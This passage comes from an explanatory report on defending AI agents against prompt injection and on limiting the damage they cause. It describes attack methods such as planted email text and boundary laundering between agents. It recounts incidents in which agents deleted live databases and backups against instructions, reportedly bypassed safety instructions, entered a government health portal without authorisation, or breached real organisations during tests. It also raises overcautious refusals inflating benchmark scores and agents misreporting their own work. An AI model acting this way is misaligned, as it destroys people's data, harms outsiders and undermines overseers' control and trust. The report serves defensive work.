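3. The interpreter reads the passport scan and labels it as private.
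4. Before sending, it compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow private files to go only to addresses in the owner's contacts. If the hotel's address isn't there, the interpreter stops and asks the owner.

The last step corrects the weakness in the two-model design. An attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt a value inside it, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the hotel's. The plan would then run as written and send the passport to the attacker. CaMeL can't detect that the address is false, but it labels the address as coming from an email and the attachment as private, and those labels are enough for it to block the message.

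The owner still has to judge whether the address belongs to the hotel, so CaMeL doesn't eliminate approval fatigue. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers acknowledge both this problem and the need for somebody to write and maintain the policies. He admits he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, after two decades of work in the field.

CaMeL also lets untrusted data determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to book a taxi once the hotel confirms the late arrival, a false confirmation will make the assistant book one. The attacker can't make the assistant do anything outside the plan, but a plan with many branches gives the attacker more actions to choose from.

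### What CaMeL stops, and what it costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel environments. It also has 35 attack goals, planted in the data the agent's tools return. The benchmark mainly measures the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026), a research paper on a different defence (not the skill of the same name), supports the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance. In its rerun, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, each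 completed 59, but Progent let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw.

SecureClaw's own developers ran this comparison. They had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their test setup, which may have made it fail some tasks. But other reruns also found a drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but its completion rate collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. The fixed plan alone was therefore not enough against those attacks, and the labels and policies blocked most of them.

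CaMeL's drawbacks come partly from its privileged model having to write code for data it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to use it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to document the exact format of every tool's output before CaMeL could perform reasonably. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is plausible for a company with a fixed set of tools but less so for an owner who adds a new one every week.

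CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so an organisation that turned the policies on could see a larger drop.

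### When one agent's output becomes another's instructions

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In their test, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent and passes a summary to a messaging agent. One record contains planted text, and the messaging agent sends the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to Julie.

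The coordinator and the database agent both follow their plans correctly. The failure occurs at the handover, when the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions. The planted text therefore reaches the one model that CaMeL is supposed to keep it away from. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan.

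The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and the values that come from tools. The instruction can contain only trusted text, such as "Send the provided content to the provided recipient", and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values are passed separately, with their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads them.

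Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacks on each model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
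| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the middle column used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those attacks too, but on AssetOpsBench it completed an average of 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL.

### Are the newest models safe without it?

The first column suggests that prompt injection has become much less of a problem. More than a third of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Tests commissioned by Anthropic on its latest models also found an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without the reviewer. If a model already resists nearly all attacks, an organisation may reasonably ask why it should accept a 13-point drop in completed tasks.

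These figures are limited evidence of safety. AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the model being tested, and its contents are public. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score of zero as general robustness, because adaptive attackers in a large test had some success against every leading model covered. A model can also score low because it is bad at completing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

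Fable 5's 1.5% is also hard to interpret because the model may have refused many of the tasks. A model that refuses to start a task can't fall for an attack during it, so frequent refusals would make the result look better than it should. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. They also report that it completed 69% of those tasks, and the two figures can't both describe a single run.

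Even a 1.5% success rate matters when an attacker can try many times, which is what Willison has in mind when he calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security. If an attacker sent 100 hostile emails and each had an independent 1.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. For GPT-5.5, the results of the 949 attacks are consistent with a true rate of 0.4%, which would give 100 emails a 33% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a near copy of a failed message will probably fail too, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

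An organisation whose assistant can send passports or payments needs a limit that still applies when the model is wrong. A resistant model is probably enough if the worst the assistant can do is write a bad summary.

### FIDES and other successors

Costa and colleagues (2025) introduced FIDES, a design of this kind that tracks labels without fixing the whole plan in advance. In May 2026, Microsoft announced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and for MCP.

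FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to someone's identity. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. Each tool is set to accept certain labels, and the framework compares these with the labels of everything the model has read so far in the run.

Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on a public GitHub project. One report contains hidden instructions to publish the project's passwords. Suppose the model follows them and opens the password file. FIDES allows this, but the run now contains private data, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data. The framework blocks the comment or, if the developer has chosen that option, asks a person to approve it. The framework would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the file-writing tool doesn't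 accept runs that contain untrusted text.

The main model can therefore read the report and choose its steps as it goes, which suits work that nobody can plan in advance. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and, like CaMeL, uses a quarantined model without tools to read it. This adds protection, but the main model then has to work from summaries.

The assistant with the mailbox would quickly run into one of FIDES's weaknesses. Once the model has seen a stranger's email, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Every later call to a protected tool is then refused or requires approval, even if it has nothing to do with the email. Microsoft concedes that this can be too cautious and is considering narrower labels.

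FIDES is also too lenient with unlabelled tools. Developers have to label each source of data, and the framework treats an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the mailbox would get no protection from hostile emails and no error message. Microsoft has asked developers whether untrusted should be the default. It probably should, because the framework would then respond to a missing label with a refusal that the developer could see, rather than letting data leak unnoticed.

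Other researchers have tried to keep CaMeL's security with fewer restrictions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which lets a single agent work step by step and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. TACIT blocked every attack but one, and it is debatable whether that one succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and a planted review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

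*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In this setting, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as an unprotected agent. A version of FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history. Neither the fixed plan nor an extra check by two other models solved the problem of fake screen content, such as a false cookie banner. The agent has to react to what it sees on the screen, so an attacker who controls part of the screen can influence which branch of the plan it follows.

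All of these designs fail when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document that an attacker has altered. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the user asks the agent to make a payment as a document directs. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside the threats they set out to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares CaMeL, FIDES, TACIT and its own system, and finds that their few remaining failures are mostly of this kind or come from the benchmark's scoring, as with the hotel review. It concludes that these cases show a limit of tracking data, not a flaw in any one design.

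That conclusion is convincing because the user has told the agent to act on the document's contents. The labels can show that the account number came from an untrusted file, but the number on an honest bill would have the same label. To tell an honest bill from a fraudulent one, someone has to compare the bill with a source that the attacker couldn't change, such as the supplier's record in the payment system.

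## What limits the damage when an agent does the wrong thing?

Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent bill because nobody compared it with the supplier's record. The size of the loss depends on how soon somebody notices, whether they can stop the agent before it pays another, and whether the bank can recover the money. Logs, audits, emergency stops and backups can't prevent the first payment, but they can limit the damage that follows.

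### What a useful log records

OpenAI's enterprise guide lists the minimum a company should record: who asked for the work, which agent did it and for which task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. An entry for the support agent might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:32:07Z",
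  "requested_by": "support-worker-17",
  "agent": "ticket-agent-03",
  "task": "ticket-4821",
  "action": "read_account",
  "target": "customer-5513",
  "destination": "accounts.example.com",
  "policy": "ticket-scope-6",
  "decision": "blocked: customer not in task",
  "effect": "none"
}
```

Ticket 4821 concerned customer 9920, but the agent tried to open the wrong account. The last two fields show that the account system denied the request and no data got out. The task number also makes it easy to find everything else the agent did for that ticket.

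No single component can supply all of these fields. According to OpenAI, the access gateway can show what the agent attempted and with what authority, the machine's monitoring can show what state the agent was in, and the harness can often help explain the purpose. A shared task number connects the three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how, without such a connection, a payment handled by several agents could go wrong and nobody could work out from the scattered logs which agent caused the error. They recommend a unified log of everything agents send each other.

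The guides differ on how much to log. The agencies want operators to monitor prompts, memory and internal reasoning as well as actions, though they warn that the logs are large, repetitive and hard to search. OpenAI is more worried about privacy, because prompts can contain customers' data. It advises keeping references and decision details while redacting sensitive content. A company could keep short entries like the one above for years, but keep full prompts for only a few weeks and let fewer people read those prompts.

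### Why agents should not write to their own logs

The agent in the agencies' patching scenario could delete the firewall logs because it had write access to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated environments without that access. The harness and the gateway can still send entries to a separate logging service, where the agent can't alter or remove them.

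The agencies also want several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, which helps protect against an agent that gives a wrong account of its own work.

SlowMist's guide includes a modest version of this comparison. The agent must note the time, full command, reason and result of every yellow-line command in that day's memory file. In version 2.7, which huamu668 reproduces, a nightly audit compares these notes with the operating system's record of commands run through `sudo`, which gives them administrative rights. Any command in the system's record that is missing from the notes should be explained.

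The comparison has two gaps on the machines SlowMist writes for. An agent that already runs as root doesn't need `sudo`, so it can make the same changes without leaving an entry in the system log. It can also edit that log. An owner can close the second gap by sending the log to another machine where the agent has no account.

### SlowMist's nightly audit

The audit runs at 03:00 in the owner's time zone and covers 13 measures, listed here from huamu668's copy.

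| | Measure | What the audit looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenClaw's built-in check | The result of its deep security audit |
| 2 | Processes and network | Open ports, the 15 heaviest processes, unusual outgoing connections |
| 3 | Sensitive folders | Files changed in the past 24 hours |
| 4 | System schedule | Tasks that the computer starts by itself |
| 5 | OpenClaw's schedule | Its jobs, compared with the expected list |
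| 6 | Logins | Recent logins and failed remote attempts |
| 7 | Key files | Fingerprints and access permissions |
| 8 | Yellow-line commands | The agent's notes, compared with `sudo` records |
| 9 | Disk | Use above 85%, new files over 100 MB |
| 10 | Environment variables | Names that suggest a secret, with the values hidden |
| 11 | Exposed secrets | Private keys and credentials stored as plain text |
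| 12 | Skills and MCP servers | Fingerprints, compared with the previous audit |
| 13 | Backup | A copy of OpenClaw's state, sent to a private repository |

The last item is for recovery, and the other 12 help detect signs of trouble. Several are aimed at an attacker's attempts to stay on the machine. For example, an attacker who can't keep a connection open might schedule a task to restore it every morning, and the fourth and fifth measures could reveal that task.

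SlowMist's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* requires the nightly summary to list all 13 results, including the healthy ones, a rule it calls "no silent pass". If the audit reported only problems, no message could mean that the machine was healthy, that the audit had crashed, or that an attacker had switched it off. Because the owner expects 13 lines, a missing one is a warning. The rule doesn't help if a compromised agent reports a false healthy result, and owners who see 13 healthy results every morning may stop reading them.

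Version 2.8 also saves the reports on disk for 30 days, so an owner can look one up if a message doesn't arrive. It isolates the audit session from the agent's ordinary workspace so that text there can't hijack the audit. The audit script runs with root rights, so anyone who altered it could run their own code as root every night. SlowMist therefore has the agent lock the script, though a root user can unlock it.

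According to the guide, the audit detects problems only after they happen and "cannot roll back damage already done". If an agent leaks a password at 03:05, the audit can't detect it until 03:00 the next night. The audit is better suited to slow problems, such as a changed skill or an unfamiliar scheduled task, which an owner can still remove before they do more harm.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

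OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because doing only one leaves something running. Suppose a hostile message misleads the support agent at 10:00. The agent obtains a token valid for an hour and orders an export of customer records, which the account system runs on its own servers. An alert reaches the security team at 10:05.

The team has to shut down the agent, revoke the token and cancel the export, then check whether any records left the company. If it only shuts down the agent, the export continues, and anyone who copied the token can use it until 11:00. Revoking the token alone should make the account system refuse new requests, but the export may still finish and the agent may still hold other credentials.

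Revoking a token may not end access everywhere at once, because some services may keep accepting it until it expires. A company can tell its credential service to stop issuing tokens, but OpenAI warns that responders must still account for those already issued. A drill can show how long access lasts after revocation.

OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It advises removing the narrowest risky capability, so that one bad ticket doesn't halt the whole support team. This works when responders know what went wrong; otherwise, it is probably safer to stop more than necessary and restore access gradually.

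Software can start containing an incident faster than people can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI would limit automated responses to containment steps that people approved in advance, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to human responders. For each deployment, it also wants organizations to document who responds and what must happen before work resumes, and to run drills before agents get broad autonomy. One drill should involve a compromised tool and another an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

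### What can be rolled back?

The agencies recommend keeping versions of an agent system so that operators can return it to a known-good state. This restores the agent but doesn't undo changes it made elsewhere. SlowMist's backup likewise copies OpenClaw's settings, workspace and scheduled jobs, so it can restore the assistant after a bad update but not a mailbox that the assistant emptied. The backup also leaves out OpenClaw's `logs` folder, which an investigator might need.

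Some of an agent's actions are harder to reverse than others. An edited document is easy to restore if the storage service keeps old versions. A deleted database can be restored from a backup, but without any changes made since then, so a company that backs up at 03:00 and loses the database at 17:00 loses 14 hours of work. A payment may be recoverable only if the bank or the recipient cooperates. A leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the record, and replacing a stolen password protects only what the thief hasn't already read.

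OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is made. It asks companies to define an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each important kind of action. Where no recovery path exists, as with leaked data, the company depends entirely on the limit and the approval.

Backups can also fail to restore everything an agent destroys. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

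The Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edit of a whole season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director didn't completely rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the producers can cut the season again, but the broadcast has moved from November to 2027. A working backup would have prevented most of this delay, whether a person or an AI agent deleted the files.

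### Four accidents in ordinary use

In 2025, Replit's coding agent erased a live database during a freeze on changes and destroyed more than 1,200 records, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was using the agent to build a product and had told it 11 times, in ordinary language, not to make changes. The agent could still change the database because the database itself did not enforce the freeze. @IT presents Claude Code's auto mode as an example of how toolmakers have since responded to such risks, but a separate credential for live data would address this risk more directly.

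An engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking cloud spending. Kiro had operator-level rights and chose to delete the live environment and rebuild it, @IT reports. Cost Explorer was then unavailable for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. A narrower credential could have prevented the deletion, as could a rule requiring independent approval to delete anything in production.

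In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS ran into an obstacle and deleted the storage that held the company's database. It had enough access to delete storage at the hosting service, Railway. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. That is too fast for anyone to press a stop button. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports that the agent bypassed safety instructions and that the backups were deleted too. The company needed to give the agent a credential that couldn't delete storage, and to keep backups that the same credential couldn't reach.

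In 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and gave it access to more files than the job required. Claude accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, then told him so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Nothing restricted Claude to a copy of the old notes. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and published a warning to others.

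The outcome could have been much worse without those copies. In December 2025, according to @IT, a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project, and it deleted the user's entire home directory, including stored passwords. The user couldn't recover the data. A sandbox limited to the project folder could have prevented the deletion.

### Two cases from AI laboratories

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the network.

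The agent's network access let it reach the portal, and nothing effectively restricted it to public material. The portal's own protection also failed. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems hadn't detected the breach.

The Australian government first heard of the June breach on 10 September, more than two months later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry in Canberra. OpenAI's four-stage response plan has no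 separate stage for notifying outsiders whose systems an agent has entered, and this case suggests it should include one.

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The Australian government is reviewing its own systems and considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

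From April to July 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which its models could carry out attacks. Because of errors in the test setup, three models breached three real organisations, and a malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests lacked a network boundary to keep the models from reaching anyone else's computers. Anthropic afterwards halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Information Age reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

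### Which boundary was missing?

| Case | Was the rule only an instruction? | Was access too broad? | Was the network open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes, to live data | Not a factor |
| Amazon Web Services | No rule reported | Yes, operator-level rights | Not a factor |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, to storage and backups | Not a factor |
| Law professor | No rule reported | Yes, to unrelated files | Not a factor |
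| OpenAI and Medicare | Unclear | No credential reported | Yes |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unclear | No credential reported | Yes |

Broad access played a part in all four ordinary accidents. In two of them, the agent also didn't follow instructions. Better wording might have helped, but Lemkin had already repeated himself 11 times. With a read-only credential for the live database, the agent could have made the same bad decision without deleting anything.

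In the two laboratory cases, the agents reached systems belonging to people who had never agreed to use the agents. Narrowing the agents' access to their owners' files would have made little difference because the harm occurred elsewhere. The relevant limit was egress control, which restricts the outside systems an agent can connect to. Where the harm occurs also affects recovery, since Baude could restore his own files but OpenAI couldn't undo its agent's access to the Australian government's files.

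An open network is harder to avoid in the Medicare case than in Anthropic's. A security test can usually run against imitation targets on a closed network, but a research agent has to visit websites that nobody listed in advance, so a short list of permitted addresses would keep it from doing its job. Its operator could instead let it read public pages but block attempts to sign in, submit data or probe a site. Such a filter would be harder to build than a closed network, and some harmful requests would look like ordinary reading.

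### What these cases can't show

Six cases can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period. They also can't show how well safeguards work, because published incidents are mostly failures, and there is usually no news story when a database blocks a deletion.

These cases probably also overrepresent harm that people notice. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Quiet leaks may therefore be underrepresented in published cases. The two laboratory cases became public partly because the companies investigated and disclosed them, so their inclusion here doesn't mean other developers have had fewer incidents.

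Some details are also uncertain. In the Swedish case, the agent's involvement is itself disputed. Mallett says Anthropic operates the coding tool Cursor, but Cursor is a separate product that can use Anthropic's models. Accounts of why an agent did something often rely on the agent's own explanation, which may be inaccurate.

A larger collection helps with some of these problems. The security company Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, according to RIAMO, and found 344 that concerned companies. Real damage occurred in 137 cases, 65 of them through deleted data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The agent almost always had access to a command line or code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. This fits the four ordinary accidents, but Cyera also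 relied on public reports, and it sells products that monitor agents.

Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This estimate assumes the person would have refused. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that assumption, so the real effect could be much smaller.
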